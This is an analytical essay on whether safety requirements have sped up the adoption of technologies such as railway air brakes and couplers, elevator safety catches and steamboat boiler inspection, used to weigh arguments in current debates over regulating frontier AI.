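# Historical analogies for safety as a driver of technological progress

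## What does it mean to say that safety drives technological progress?

Railways, elevators, mains electricity, airliners and prescription medicines were all dangerous when they were new, and all became safer as they spread. Historians can ask whether becoming safer helped each of them spread or only happened at the same time. The question is now also political, because governments are deciding how strictly to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), and people on both sides of the debate cite these older technologies.

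Those who want few rules argue that safety requirements slow AI down and that the delay harms people. Marc Andreessen, an investor who sits on the board of Meta, wrote in a 2023 manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He has also compared resistance to AI with Britain's nineteenth-century "red flag" laws, which required a man with a flag to walk ahead of each motor vehicle. Crooked Timber's *The red flag (not that one)* (2026) disputes that comparison. Their opponents cite brakes, aircraft and seat belts as counterexamples. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in mid-2026 for binding rules like those for cars, airplanes and drugs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). Both sides use some of the same cases. The James Madison Institute (2026), a think tank in Florida, reads the history of steamboats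 and railroads as an argument against precautionary rules.

### Three claims that people run together

A safety device is a piece of technology that reduces harm, whether or not anyone requires it. A safety requirement is a rule, standard or condition of sale, insurance or use that obliges makers or operators to limit harm. Governments, insurers and trade bodies can all impose one. For example, Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, nine years before the US federal government required belts in all new cars, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recount in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

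Adoption means how widely and quickly a technology comes into use, as distinct from its invention or performance. With these terms, "safety drives progress" can mean three things.

"Safety drives technological progress" can be a claim about engineering, meaning that a safety device made new uses possible. A critic of regulation can accept this claim without changing their view. If better brakes let a railway run more trains, the railway has its own reason to buy them, even if no law requires it to.

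The claim that safety drives technological progress can be a claim about sequence, that adoption grew faster after a safety requirement came in. A critic can accept this and still argue that the technology grew in spite of the rule. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* goes straight from sequence to cause when it credits the adaptability of aviation's rulebook with having "fueled the growth" of an industry that carries 5 billion passengers a year. Jet engines and rising incomes would also help explain that growth. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper that calls the choice between regulation and innovation a false dichotomy, cites a more than 1,000-fold improvement in aviation safety, but that figure doesn't show whether people flew more because of the rules.

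It can also be a causal claim that the safety requirement made adoption faster than it would otherwise have been. Only this claim contradicts the view that rules slow progress, and it is by far the hardest to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the requirement.

### Five mechanisms

There are five recurring ways a requirement could speed up a technology.

Safety can drive progress by *lifting a physical limit*, which means that a safety device lets a machine run faster, larger or in places where it could not run before. In the same way, a cyclist with good brakes can safely ride down a steep hill faster than one without them. The standard example is the air brake on trains. The operator pays for the device but usually also benefits, because the same machine can do more work. This mechanism therefore makes a weaker case than the others for making safety devices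 mandatory, unless the device protects people other than those who must buy it.

A used-car buyer cannot tell a sound engine from a bad one, so they offer a low price for either. If an independent inspection shows that the engine is sound, they will offer more. This is an example of *buyer trust*, in which proof of safety brings in customers who could not judge the risk themselves. Buyers gain, and so do makers of sound products. Makers of poor products lose sales, and all sellers must pay for the test, which burdens small firms most when the fee is fixed.

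Plugs and sockets illustrate the *common standard*. Nobody wants to buy a safer plug that fits no socket in the house, and the sockets don't get installed because no builder wants to fit them for a plug that nobody owns. A requirement can make everyone adopt compatible equipment that none would adopt alone. Nearly all users gain once the change is complete, but it imposes costs on those who have to scrap working equipment and on any manufacturer whose design is not chosen.

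*Insurance and liability* give people a financial reason to take precautions. A home insurer that charges less for a house with smoke alarms gives the owner a reason to fit them, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives a shopkeeper a reason to salt an icy step. Clear rules about who pays after an accident can also attract lenders and customers who would avoid an open-ended risk. Careful operators pay lower premiums than careless ones, but injured people gain only if the cover extends to them. Insurers sometimes organise safety testing themselves. The Roots of Progress' *No silver bullet* describes how American fire insurers created Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical products, and how customers came to trust and value its label.

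*Avoided backlash* is the benefit of preventing accidents that would otherwise lead to bans, lawsuits and lost customers. If one stall in a food market poisons its customers, people avoid the other stalls too. Preventing a poisoning therefore benefits every stallholder, including those who spend nothing on hygiene, but only the careful ones pay for it. This is a good argument for requiring hygiene measures. The mechanism is also very hard to observe, because when it works, the backlash doesn't happen.

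These five effects differ from a similar one, in which a large firm may welcome a costly rule because its smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, made this point to a US House committee in September 2025, quoting the line that "paperwork favors the powerful". The Los Angeles Times columnist, who does want AI regulated, similarly suspects that AI companies favour regulation so long as they design it. An industry's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule speeds up the technology. The same caution applies to aviation, whose leaders campaigned for the American law of 1926.

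Faster adoption can also harm people. Crooked Timber reports that cars killed more than 7,000 people in Britain in 1934, about 70 per cent of them pedestrians and cyclists, when barely a tenth of households owned a car. Economists call harm to people who don't make, sell or use a technology "external harm". If a measure puts more cars on the road by making driving safer for drivers, it may increase this harm. People may also respond to a safety measure by taking more risks, which offsets some or all of its benefit. For example, a driver might go faster because they are wearing a seat belt. This is called risk compensation.

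### How people make the argument about AI

The argument mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its published versions differ a good deal in strength.

Bommasani and colleagues wrote their report at the request of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed an AI safety bill in the same month that he asked for it. Under the heading "A False Safety-Innovation Binary", they argue that seat belts do not interfere with what a car is for, and that national belt laws neither made American carmakers less competitive than foreign ones nor made cars unaffordable. They also cite a federal estimate that belts have saved over 8,900 lives a year. The example supports the claim that safety rules and a successful industry are compatible, and counts against the view that every safety rule cripples its industry, but it gives no reason to believe that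 belts sold more cars. Their argument about building codes is less rigorous. They observe that homes get built every day despite very prescriptive standards, which is true but does not show how many homes builders would put up under lighter ones. They do attach conditions to their argument, saying that a rule should be specific, align companies' incentives with public safety, and leave the beneficial use of the technology intact.

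Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of technology, argues instead in The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* that safety is a part of progress. Inventing the seat belt was progress in cars, working out how to run clinical trials was progress in medicine, and AI safety mechanisms will be progress in AI. This seems right as far as it goes, but it answers by definition a factual question that the two camps dispute. A clinical trial can count as progress in Crawford's sense and still delay a drug's adoption for years. He acknowledges that concern for safety has "stunted nuclear power" and delayed lifesaving treatments. His second argument does address speed, by making a political forecast about avoiding backlash. People already worry about AI, so if its supporters offer no plan for continuing development safely, somebody else's plan will prevail, and AI could stall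 for decades as nuclear power did.

The claim takes its fully causal form in Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They propose that independent experts with access to confidential information should check AI companies' safety and security claims, and they predict that credible audits would unlock broader adoption. Four routes lead there in their account:

- Businesses and government agencies that cannot evaluate a model themselves could rely on the auditor's judgement.
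- A company that deployed an audited model could show afterwards that it had taken reasonable care.
- Insurers, some of which now exclude AI-related harms altogether, would get the data that they need to price the risk.
- Fewer serious incidents would mean less danger of an industry-wide setback like the one after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

Most of the five mechanisms appear here, though the proposed "common reference point" is shared information, not compatible equipment, and nothing in the list removes a physical limit. The evidence is weak because, as the paper acknowledges, frontier AI auditing as it defines the term does not yet exist, so no one can compare the sales of audited and unaudited models under such a regime. The paper also warns that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones may bear the cost and fall behind their competitors.

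People in aviation make the same prediction in less detail. In September 2026 Hassan Shahidi, head of the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, said in the Straits Times article *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* that a sound safety regime can help innovation, because the public adopts a new technology more readily once it trusts that someone is managing the risks. Days earlier, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, had suggested that AI may eventually need a regime like civil aviation's to foster trust. Alan Tan, a professor of aviation law, said in the same article that the comparison is incomplete, since no one disputes the need for rigorous aircraft safety but there is little agreement on how far AI should put safety first.

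In another version of the claim, safety work improves the model itself. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one, and it is negative if alignment improves performance. Much of the discussion concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. If RLHF makes a model more useful as well as better behaved, it is similar to the brakes that let a cyclist ride faster.

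Some safety proposals don't promise faster progress. Michael Parekh (2026) reports in his newsletter that in late 2026 Amodei proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build the next AI systems. The rule is meant to slow that process, so its defenders have to rely mainly on the harm it would prevent.

Vance Ginn's *Washington Should Let America's AI Flourish* states the opposing view most clearly. Ginn argues that rules imposed before any harm occurs address visible risks but hide their own costs: "startups never launched, tools never deployed, patients never helped". An opinion piece in the Idaho State Journal, *The only thing we have to fear is government AI intervention itself*, argues from history that inventors built cars and smartphones without asking permission, and that government set rules of the road but never took control of the automobile itself. The distinction between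 policing conduct and approving products in advance is useful because the two kinds of requirement may affect adoption quite differently. But the historical account is too simple, because the 1968 seat belt mandate regulated the car itself.

Ginn's unlaunched start-ups are also a counterfactual. Claims that a rule held a technology back, like claims that it pushed the technology forward, require comparing what happened with what would have happened without the rule, so the outcome alone can't establish either.

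### Four questions for any case

A historical case can involve a safety device without a safety requirement. If operators fitted the device because it was profitable, the case is evidence about engineering rather than about rules. A law that nobody enforces hardly counts as a requirement.

*Did adoption or performance rise afterwards?* This can be measured in passengers, tonnage, sales or speed. A fall in deaths is good, but it doesn't show that adoption or performance rose.

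*Is there a comparison case without the requirement?* The best evidence comes from a country, state or company that didn't have the rule while others did. A before-and-after comparison is weaker. According to the Los Angeles Times column, regulation of a technology almost always arrives well after its harms have become plain. By then the technology is usually already spreading, and it would probably have kept spreading for a while whatever the government did.

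*No silver bullet* lists seat belts, crumple zones, traffic lights, divided highways, driver licensing and campaigns against drunk driving among the changes that improved road safety. A graph alone can't separate the contribution of one rule from the effects of other changes made at the same time.

We can apply these questions to Andreessen's own example, the red flag law. It was certainly a requirement, but Parliament aimed it at steam traction engines and dropped the flag in 1878, some years before Karl Benz built the first petrol car, so the flag cannot have held back petrol cars. Other parts of the law lasted until 1896, when England had at most a few dozen cars. That number is equally consistent with the law suppressing the car and with cars being rare because they were new and expensive. Choosing between these explanations would require figures for a similar country without the law,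 which Crooked Timber does not give.

The same history also contains a case for the other side, though it too is incomplete. Britain scrapped its speed limits for cars in 1931. In 1935 it introduced a limit of 30 miles per hour in built-up areas and this time enforced it, with more than 75,000 speeding fines in the first calendar year. Road deaths fell by more than 10 per cent in the first year, but Crooked Timber gives no figures on whether people bought more or fewer cars because of the limit.

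## Did brakes and couplers make railways more productive?

American railways offer better evidence than British roads, because an economic historian has estimated how much money their two best-known safety devices saved. These are the air brake, which lets the driver brake every car from the locomotive, and the automatic coupler, which joins two cars without a man standing between them. Congress required both in 1893. The popular argument is that trains with better brakes could run faster and pull more, so the brake made the modern railway possible.

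### Hand brakes, links and pins

In the 1860s, a brakeman slowed a car by turning a handwheel at its end, according to Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*. On freight trains he did this from the top of the moving car, then climbed across to the next one. Some brakemen fell, and others hit overhead bridges. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* puts deaths from these two causes at 3.25 per thousand trainmen in 1889.

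Coupling killed fewer men but maimed many. The usual coupler was an iron loop, called a link, which fitted into a socket on each car and was held there by a pin. A worker had to stand between the cars as they came together, guide the link in by hand, and pull his hand out in time. According to the Linda Hall Library, missing fingers marked a worker as experienced. In 1893 one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died, according to McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, a history for the US railway safety regulator. Makers of artificial limbs advertised directly to railway workers.

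Railways paid little when their workers were killed or injured. Courts usually rejected a claim if the worker had accepted the risk or a fellow employee had caused the accident, and Aldrich estimates that before 1908 a worker's death cost a railway perhaps $200. Better equipment could therefore save many lives but save the company almost nothing in accident costs.

### How the air brake works

George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869. A steam pump on the locomotive compressed air into a tank. To stop, the driver let this air into a pipe that ran under the whole train, and the pressure pushed a piston on each car, which applied the brakes. If the pipe broke, as it did when a coupling failed and the train came apart, the air escaped and the driver could no longer apply the brakes.

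Westinghouse's automatic brake, which followed within a few years, reversed the principle, so that a loss of pressure applies the brakes. *The Westinghouse Air-Brake*, a chapter in a manual for locomotive drivers of the period, lists the parts. The pump, the main tank and the driver's valve are on the locomotive, and the train pipe runs back from them. Each car has its own small reservoir of air, a brake cylinder with a piston, and a device called a triple valve that connects them. The system works in three steps:

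1. While the train runs, the driver keeps the train pipe full of compressed air. The triple valve lets some of it into the car's reservoir and leaves the brake cylinder empty, so the brakes are off.
2. To stop, the driver lets air out of the train pipe. The pressure in the reservoir is now higher than in the pipe, which makes the triple valve shift and connect the reservoir to the cylinder. The stored air drives the piston out and applies the brakes.
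3. To release the brakes, the driver pumps the pipe back up. The valve returns to its first position, the cylinder empties and the reservoir refills.

If the train breaks in two, the hose between the cars tears and air escapes from the pipe in both halves. Each triple valve shifts as it would if the driver had braked. The rear half stops without a locomotive or anyone on the roof to set the brakes, because every car carries its own supply of air.

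Better brakes can allow trains to be faster and heavier. If a train of mass *m* travels at speed *v* on level track, and its brakes exert a total force *F*, it stops in a distance of *mv*²/2*F*. Doubling the speed quadruples the distance, so a train that needs 500 feet to stop from 20 miles per hour needs 2,000 feet from 40. Doubling the weight doubles the distance, unless the braking force also doubles. Going downhill, gravity cancels part of the braking force, and on a steep enough slope the train doesn't stop at all. Hand brakes add a delay while brakemen move from car to car. According to *The Westinghouse Air-Brake*, drivers without good brakes had to slow down well before every point where another train might be, or risk a collision.

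So the air brake could in principle lift a physical limit. The railways' own purchases are the first evidence on whether that limit was holding them back.

### Why passenger trains had air brakes and freight trains did not

Passenger railways bought the new brake quickly. Usselman (1984) judged in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* that the switch was almost complete by 1877. By 1889, 23,540 of the country's 25,665 passenger cars (about 92 per cent) had the automatic version, compared with fewer than 8 per cent of freight cars.

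Usselman gives several reasons for the gap, including public alarm about passenger accidents and technical faults in the brake. The most relevant here is that freight cars travelled between companies' lines, in trains that mixed cars from many railways. The brake's air pipe has to run unbroken from the locomotive, so a car without a pipe cuts off every car behind it. Suppose 8 per cent of freight cars have air brakes and a yard assembles a train of 40 cars at random. About three will have brakes, and those will be useful only if somebody shunts them to the front.

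A company that bought brakes for all its freight cars would therefore pay the full cost, but many of those cars would run on lines where nobody connected the brakes, and the company would receive other companies' unbraked cars in return. Each company would do better to wait until the others had bought brakes. Couplers presented the same difficulty, since an automatic coupler works automatically only with a compatible one. This is the common-standard problem from the plug and socket example, and it involved over a million freight cars.

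Some railways escaped this problem. The Union Pacific, Central Pacific, Santa Fe and Northern Pacific adopted air brakes for freight in the early 1880s. They had mountain grades, and Usselman adds that common ownership among the western companies made it easier for them to act at the same time. By 1891, with no federal law in force, 75 to 80 per cent of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had air brakes, according to notes to a history of the western railways published by Stanford University. The Pennsylvania Railroad bought them for cars that carried livestock, a valuable cargo. History Nebraska's *Air Brakes* reports that an experimental train with Westinghouse brakes ran from Chicago to Denver in May 1884. It was a through freight of twenty-three cars, which avoided the problem of mixing in other cars along the way.

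### The Burlington trials

The freight problem needed a technical solution as well as an agreement. The Master Car Builders' Association, a trade body that set standards for railway cars, formed a committee on freight brakes chaired by Godfrey Rhodes, an official of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad. In 1886 the committee tested rival brakes on long freight trains.

Westinghouse's brake had worked well on short passenger trains, but it did badly here. When the driver let air out of the train pipe, the air escaped only at the front, so the pressure at the rear fell much later. The rear cars were still rolling at full speed when the front cars began to brake, and ran into them, sometimes violently. The Burlington's files, which Usselman used, also contain letters about shocks from managers at three of the western railways.

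The committee held a second round in the spring of 1887, and by that autumn Westinghouse had a solution. He widened the train pipe and changed the triple valve on each car so that, in an emergency stop, it released air from the pipe directly into that car's brake cylinder. A sudden drop in pressure at the front now spread down the whole train almost at once. In November the Decatur Daily Republican's *Air-Brakes for Freight Trains* reported that a freight train with the new equipment had stopped several times from 20 miles per hour within half a dozen car lengths.

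A trade association's demanding public test prompted this redesign, not a law. The leading brake failed the test, and a brake that passed could win the whole freight market. If a law had required brakes in 1885, before this testing, hundreds of thousands of cars might have had a brake that caused dangerous shocks.

The car builders' association chose a standard coupler in much the same period. In 1887 it adopted the type Eli Janney had patented in 1873, which resembles two hands with their fingertips hooked together, and in 1888 it obtained a partial waiver of the patent rights. Webb explains in *The Economics Of Railroad Construction* that the association standardised only the coupler's outline. Manufacturers could therefore still compete on the internal mechanism, as long as their couplers joined with everyone else's. This reduced the disadvantage that a common standard usually creates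 for rival manufacturers.

### What the law added

By 1888 the railways had a brake and a coupler that worked, but most still didn't install either on their freight cars. In 1890 about a tenth of freight cars had automatic couplers and slightly fewer had air brakes. Railway companies told Congress that adoption was as fast as possible, while others argued that the devices were unproven. The statistician of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railway regulator, concluded that the facts did not support the claim of satisfactory progress.

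Railways also faced a growing number of conflicting state safety laws. McDonald reports that this led part of the industry to favour a federal rule, although railways generally opposed safety legislation because of its cost.

The Safety Appliance Act of March 1893 had four main provisions:

- Every car in interstate traffic needed couplers that joined automatically on impact and that a man could release without going between the cars.
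- Every train needed enough cars with power brakes for the driver to control its speed without hand brakes.
- Each violation carried a fine of $100.
- A worker whom unlawful equipment injured no longer lost his claim because he had known about it and stayed in the job.

The fourth provision is an example of the insurance and liability mechanism, since it moved some of the cost of an accident from the worker to the company. The Act did not specify a design. It let the railways' own association set the height of the couplings, and the ICC would set it if the association failed to. In effect, Congress left the standard to the industry but set a deadline for meeting it and made each railway certain that the others would comply.

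Railways originally had until 1 January 1898 to comply, but the ICC extended the deadline to August 1900 after many said that the depression of the mid-1890s had left them unable to pay. Railroad Gazette's *Safety Appliances on Cars and Engines*, which gives figures for the years to 1897, lists only 42 companies with all their equipment fitted and 483 with some of it. By Webb's figures, fewer than 12 per cent of locomotives and cars had train brakes in 1889, and fewer than 8 per cent had automatic couplers. By mid-1903, 81 per cent had brakes and 99 per cent had automatic couplers, according to *Railway Equipment*, a summary of official returns. Brakes probably lagged because the law required couplers on every car but brakes only on enough cars in each train. Congress tightened the brake rule in 1903, and by 1910 over 98 per cent of equipment had brakes.

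Aldrich and Fishlow disagree about how much the law mattered to adoption. Aldrich thinks railways began installing the devices after 1888 because they promised higher productivity as well as safety, and on that view the law sped up a change already under way. Fishlow thinks legislation was needed to secure adoption, and points out that freight brakes spread slowly in Europe, where no law required them. That comparison is useful but imprecise, since European freight trains differed in other ways. The law very probably made freight adoption faster, but the size of the effect is unclear because the technical problems had been solved only five years before the law and a severe depression followed almost immediately after it.

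### Did fewer men die?

According to McDonald's yearly counts, coupling accidents killed 310 trainmen and injured 8,753 in 1893, and killed 198 and injured 3,116 in 1908. The number of trainmen grew from about 180,000 to 282,000 over the same period, so the death rate from coupling fell from 1.7 to 0.7 per thousand trainmen.

These totals slightly overstate the law's effect. Much of the fall came in 1894, when deaths dropped to 181. The depression had reduced the workforce by then, and the law's final deadline was still years away. The change around that deadline is stronger evidence. Between 1899 and 1901, coupling injuries fell from 28 to 11 per thousand trainmen while the workforce grew, and the new couplers were probably a substantial cause.

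Trainmen's overall death rate fell less than their death rate from coupling and braking. In Aldrich's figures, deaths from falls and overhead obstructions declined from 3.25 to 2.03 per thousand between 1889 and 1901, but deaths from all causes declined only from 8.52 to 7.35. Deaths from causes other than coupling and braking rose from about 3.5 to 4.5 per thousand, which cancelled nearly half of the decline in coupling and braking deaths. These figures can't show whether better brakes encouraged riskier running or whether busier lines simply had more collisions. Over the same years the death rate of British trainmen almost halved.

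### How much the devices were worth

Engineers have long credited the air brake with much more than saving brakemen. Webb thought very heavy freight trains would be "absolutely unsafe" at almost any speed without it. A railway spokesman claimed in 1912 that going back to the brakes of twenty years earlier for a single day would practically paralyse the country's business. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' notice *#273 Westinghouse Automatic Air Brake* still credits Westinghouse's triple valve with helping to expand economies.

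Fishlow (1966), in *The Railroad Sector, 1840–1910*, tested this kind of claim by asking what it would have cost to carry the traffic of 1910 with the equipment of 1870. He took the main economic benefit of brakes and couplers to be speed, and assumed that trains without them would have run a third slower. He considered this assumption generous, because trains in 1910 were hardly faster than they had been twenty years earlier.

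Running trains a third slower would have required only about 3 per cent more rolling stock, at a cost of $4.9 million a year, because freight cars spent about 16 per cent of their time moving in trains and the rest in loading, sorting and repair. Crews would have worked 50 per cent more hours, adding $113.7 million in wages, but the trains would have used $42 million less fuel. The net cost would have been about $77 million, equivalent to a rise of roughly 3 per cent in railway rates.

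Fishlow made similar calculations for three other changes:

| Change between 1870 and 1910 | Estimated saving in 1910 | Main source of the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Air brakes and automatic couplers | $77 million | Fewer crew hours |
| Steel rails | $479 million | Longer-lasting track and heavier locomotives |
| More powerful locomotives, beyond what steel rails explain | $420 million | Fewer trains for the same freight |
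| Larger freight cars | $329 million | Less dead weight for each ton of freight |

Steel rails show why the gap is so wide. An iron rail wore out after perhaps 8 million tons of traffic, and the average mile of track carried 2.4 million tons in 1910, so iron rails would have lasted little more than three years. Replacing them would have cost almost $200 million a year, whereas railways spent under $17 million on rails. Iron rails were also too weak for locomotives weighing much more than 50 tons, and the average locomotive in 1910 weighed 70 tons. With lighter locomotives, railways would have had to run 40 per cent more freight journeys, at an extra cost of $279 million.

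The four changes together saved about $1.3 billion, 6 per cent of it from brakes and couplers. Fishlow compared this saving with the railways' total gain in productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour, capital and materials. The four changes account for between 36 and 75 per cent of the gain since 1870, depending on how one treats track that companies had built ahead of demand, and he settles on about half. Under the same range of assumptions, brakes and couplers account for only 2 to 4 per cent.

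He also doubts that the air brake allowed trains to be heavier. Freight trains were growing heavier well before most of them had air brakes, and a company could control a longer train by adding brakemen. Heavier trains may even have led to better brakes, rather than the reverse. The preface to a brake textbook by the International Correspondence Schools (1913) describes longer, heavier and faster trains repeatedly outgrowing their brakes, which engineers then had to improve.

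Fishlow acknowledges that his calculations are crude. His $77 million covers longer hours but not the wages of additional brakemen. If hand-braked trains had needed crews half as large again, the wage bill would have risen by about another $170 million. That would triple his figure but still leave it below each of the other three. A longer study might also rank brakes and couplers higher. Fishlow notes that trains grew greatly after 1910 and that this growth may have depended on better brakes and couplers. His method also leaves out most of the benefit to workers, because it counts only what accidents cost the railways, and a brakeman's death cost them very little.

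### Why did railways wait?

Fishlow also concludes that railways delayed adopting air brakes and couplers because the devices weren't worth much to them. Steel rails cost considerably more than iron ones and no law required them, yet they made up almost 30 per cent of track by 1880 and 80 per cent by 1890. He argues that the properties of air brakes and couplers were well known, so ignorance can't explain why railways adopted them more slowly than steel rails. He also gives little weight to the problem of mixed trains, because many railways were large enough to run mostly their own cars.

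Usselman read the managers' letters and disagrees about what they knew. An estimate of savings in 1910 does not show what a manager expected in 1884. Usselman writes that Fishlow's analysis may be correct in hindsight, but that managers at the time did not fully understand how the brakes would affect their costs and argued at length about whether higher speeds were profitable.

The comparison with steel rails is also flawed. A rail stays where its owner puts it, so a company that laid steel got the whole benefit even if its neighbours kept iron. A larger freight car is useful in any train, but an air brake's usefulness depends on the equipment of the other cars, so we would expect slow adoption whether the brake was worth a little or a lot. The experience of the western railways doesn't show how much it was worth either, because their steep grades made brakes more valuable while their common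 ownership made it easier to act together.

Fishlow's own figures suggest that delaying the safety appliances was costly. He estimates that railways spent an extra $80 million or more on steel rails in the 1870s, and describes the later cost of the safety appliances as comparable. If that is right, equipment that initially cost about $80 million was saving $77 million a year by 1910. The return must have been much lower in the 1890s, when traffic was lighter, and the number of freight cars to equip roughly doubled by 1910. Even so, the equipment looks like a sound investment that most companies had declined to make. The savings depended on whole trains having brakes, which no single company could arrange, and the Act gave each company reason to expect that the others would pay too.

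## Did tests, inspection and insurance help elevators, boilers and electricity to spread?

A building owner who pays for a safe elevator gets the full benefit because it doesn't have to work with anyone else's, whereas a railway that bought air brakes needed other railways to buy them too. In the usual story, Elisha Otis, a mechanic from Yonkers, New York, cut the rope of his own elevator before a crowd in 1854, the platform stayed up, and this demonstration of safety led to skyscrapers and the modern city.

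### The Otis catch

Otis's platform ran between two wooden uprights, each with ratchet teeth down its inner side. The hoisting rope was attached to a stiff spring on top of the platform. While the rope carried the load, its tension bent the spring and held pads clear of the teeth. If the rope broke, the spring straightened and pushed the pads into the teeth, stopping the platform within a few inches without anyone having to act.

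In Elevator World's *Elisha Otis’ “Improved Elevator”*, the architectural historian Lee Gray checked the story of the demonstration against documents from the time. The New York Tribune did report in May 1854 that Otis rode the platform at the city's Crystal Palace exhibition and occasionally cut the rope. Gray found no evidence that Otis called out "All safe, gentlemen, all safe", or that the showman P. T. Barnum, who ran the exhibition, paid him to appear.

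*Lifted*, a cultural history of the elevator (Bernard, 2014), argues that the public hardly noticed Otis's demonstration of his safety catch. The New York Times covered the exhibition almost daily but never mentioned Otis. Bernard traces the legend of the demonstration to an account that Otis's son Charles wrote in 1911, when the family firm dominated the industry. Bernard somewhat overstates the lack of attention, since Gray found illustrated articles about the catch in British, German and American journals from before the end of 1854.

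The idea of a safety catch wasn't new either. In Elevator World's *Elisha Otis at Crystal Palace, Part 2*, Gray describes a very similar catch that George Prior designed for British mines in 1807, and counts about 30 British patent applications for such devices between 1855 and 1861. Without Otis, somebody else would probably have sold a catch within a few years.

By December 1859 Otis had sold 118 elevators in eleven states, and no law required anyone to buy one with a safety catch. His advertisement claimed that breaking ropes on other makes had killed ten men in New York City in four years, and that his own elevators had killed nobody. This is a seller's account, but it shows that he expected safety to attract buyers.

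In 1859 a Boston engineer named Albert Betteley pointed out a weakness in the catch, which worked only if the rope went slack. If the machinery failed further along, or the broken rope dragged, enough tension could remain to hold the pads back while the platform gathered speed. Gray's *A Brief History of Lift Safety Devices 1835-1935* describes an accident in February 1861, when a badly secured rope came loose at the fifth floor of a New York factory. The catch did not engage until the second floor, and the shock killed a worker. Otis blamed a distorted frame and said he had never guaranteed that his elevators were perfectly safe. In 1865 Charles Otis patented a brake that responded to the car's speed instead of to a slack rope.

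### From freight to skyscrapers

Most of Otis's early customers wanted to lift goods. According to Bernard, Otis installed a passenger elevator in the Haughwout store in New York in 1857, but the owners removed it three years later because the public wouldn't accept it. Gray found no published account of any Otis passenger elevator from 1855 to 1861. Neither version suggests that the demonstration had won over the public.

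Another inventor's elevator provides better evidence for buyer trust. Otis Tufts's 1859 design had no hoisting rope. The enclosed car worked like a nut on a huge steam-driven screw that ran the height of the shaft. PBS's *The Other Elevator Inventor*, by a descendant of Tufts, reports that the one in New York's Fifth Avenue Hotel ran for 15 years without incident. Tufts sold only two, and Gray considers the design far too complex and expensive to spread. But the two hotels that bought it paid heavily for a machine whose main advantage was that no rope could break, and guests came to ride it.

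Hotels adopted passenger elevators during the 1860s, and office buildings followed around 1870. The owners of the Sears Building in Boston regarded theirs as an experiment, according to Elevator World's *The Passenger Elevator’s First Decade*. Their stated doubt was whether anyone in a hurry would wait half a minute for the car. In New York, an insurance company opened a new building in May 1870 and had to add an elevator within three months to rent the upper floors, according to a company history quoted in Office Museum's *office buildings*. Tenants' reluctance to climb stairs seems to have been the main obstacle to renting those floors.

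Elevators then helped buildings grow taller, but they were only one of several changes that did. Bernard puts the practical limit without them at about six storeys, because tenants wouldn't climb further. New York buildings reached about eleven storeys around 1875. Going higher in masonry required such thick lower walls that the owner lost more rent on the lower floors than the added floors brought in. Steel frames removed that limit in the 1880s. Hydraulic elevators then limited buildings to eighteen to twenty storeys, until faster electric ones replaced them. The Woolworth Building reached 55 storeys in 1913.

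A reliable way to stop a fall was therefore probably necessary for tall buildings, but it didn't have to be Otis's. In France and Germany, passenger elevators spread only after 1867, with a hydraulic design that pushed the car up from below on a piston. Tall buildings also harmed people nearby. In 1871 the Philadelphia Inquirer warned that they would take light and air from the lower storeys on narrow streets.

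### Why high pressure is useful and dangerous

Early elevators ran on steam, as did factories and riverboats, and steam was much more dangerous than a fraying rope. If steam at an average pressure *p* pushes a piston of area *A* through *N* strokes of length *L* a minute, the engine's power is *pALN*. Doubling the pressure doubles the power without a bigger engine, which left more room for cargo on a riverboat.

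The same pressure also stretches the boiler's shell. In a cylindrical boiler of diameter *d* with walls of thickness *t*, a pressure *p* produces a stress of *pd*/2*t* around the shell. Doubling the pressure therefore doubles the stress, unless the maker uses thicker metal or a narrower shell.

When a boiler bursts, some of its hot water also turns to steam. At 110 pounds per square inch above the surrounding air, the water in a working boiler is at about 344°F, well above its normal boiling point of 212°F. When the shell opens and the pressure drops, about a seventh of the water turns to steam almost at once, and the steam fills roughly 1,600 times the space that water did.

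Boilers exploded from low water as well as high pressure. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, point out that most steamboat boiler explosions happened at or near docks. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat stopped, while the fire kept burning. As the water level fell, the fire overheated and weakened the exposed metal. The remedy was a separately driven pump, which rivermen called a "doctor", and boats were widely adopting it just before 1852.

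### Three steamboat laws

Alabama passed a steamboat inspection law in 1826, and five other states followed within a decade. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective, because each applied only to travel within its own state. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people, and Congress passed the first federal safety regulation that summer.

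The 1838 law required boat owners to have their boilers inspected, but specified no test or pressure limit. District judges chose the inspectors, owners paid them, and each inspector decided for himself what counted as a sound boiler. People who understood boilers often had a financial interest in building them, which disqualified them from inspecting. The law also required courts to presume negligence after an explosion, which increased owners' liability.

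The law that the U.S. Congress passed in August 1852 was much more specific about passenger steamers:

- Inspectors had to test every boiler with water pressure before use and again each year.
- A new high-pressure boiler 42 inches across, with good iron plates a quarter of an inch thick, could work at no more than 110 pounds per square inch, and had to pass a test at 165. Inspectors rated other high-pressure boilers by comparison with this one.
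- Each boat needed gauges for water and steam, and metal plugs that melted and let steam out if the boiler grew too hot.
- The pumps had to keep the boilers supplied whether or not the boat was moving.
- Pilots and engineers needed licences.

Testing a boiler with cold water is much safer than testing it with steam. Cold water stores little energy, so a boiler that fails the test only leaks or splits.

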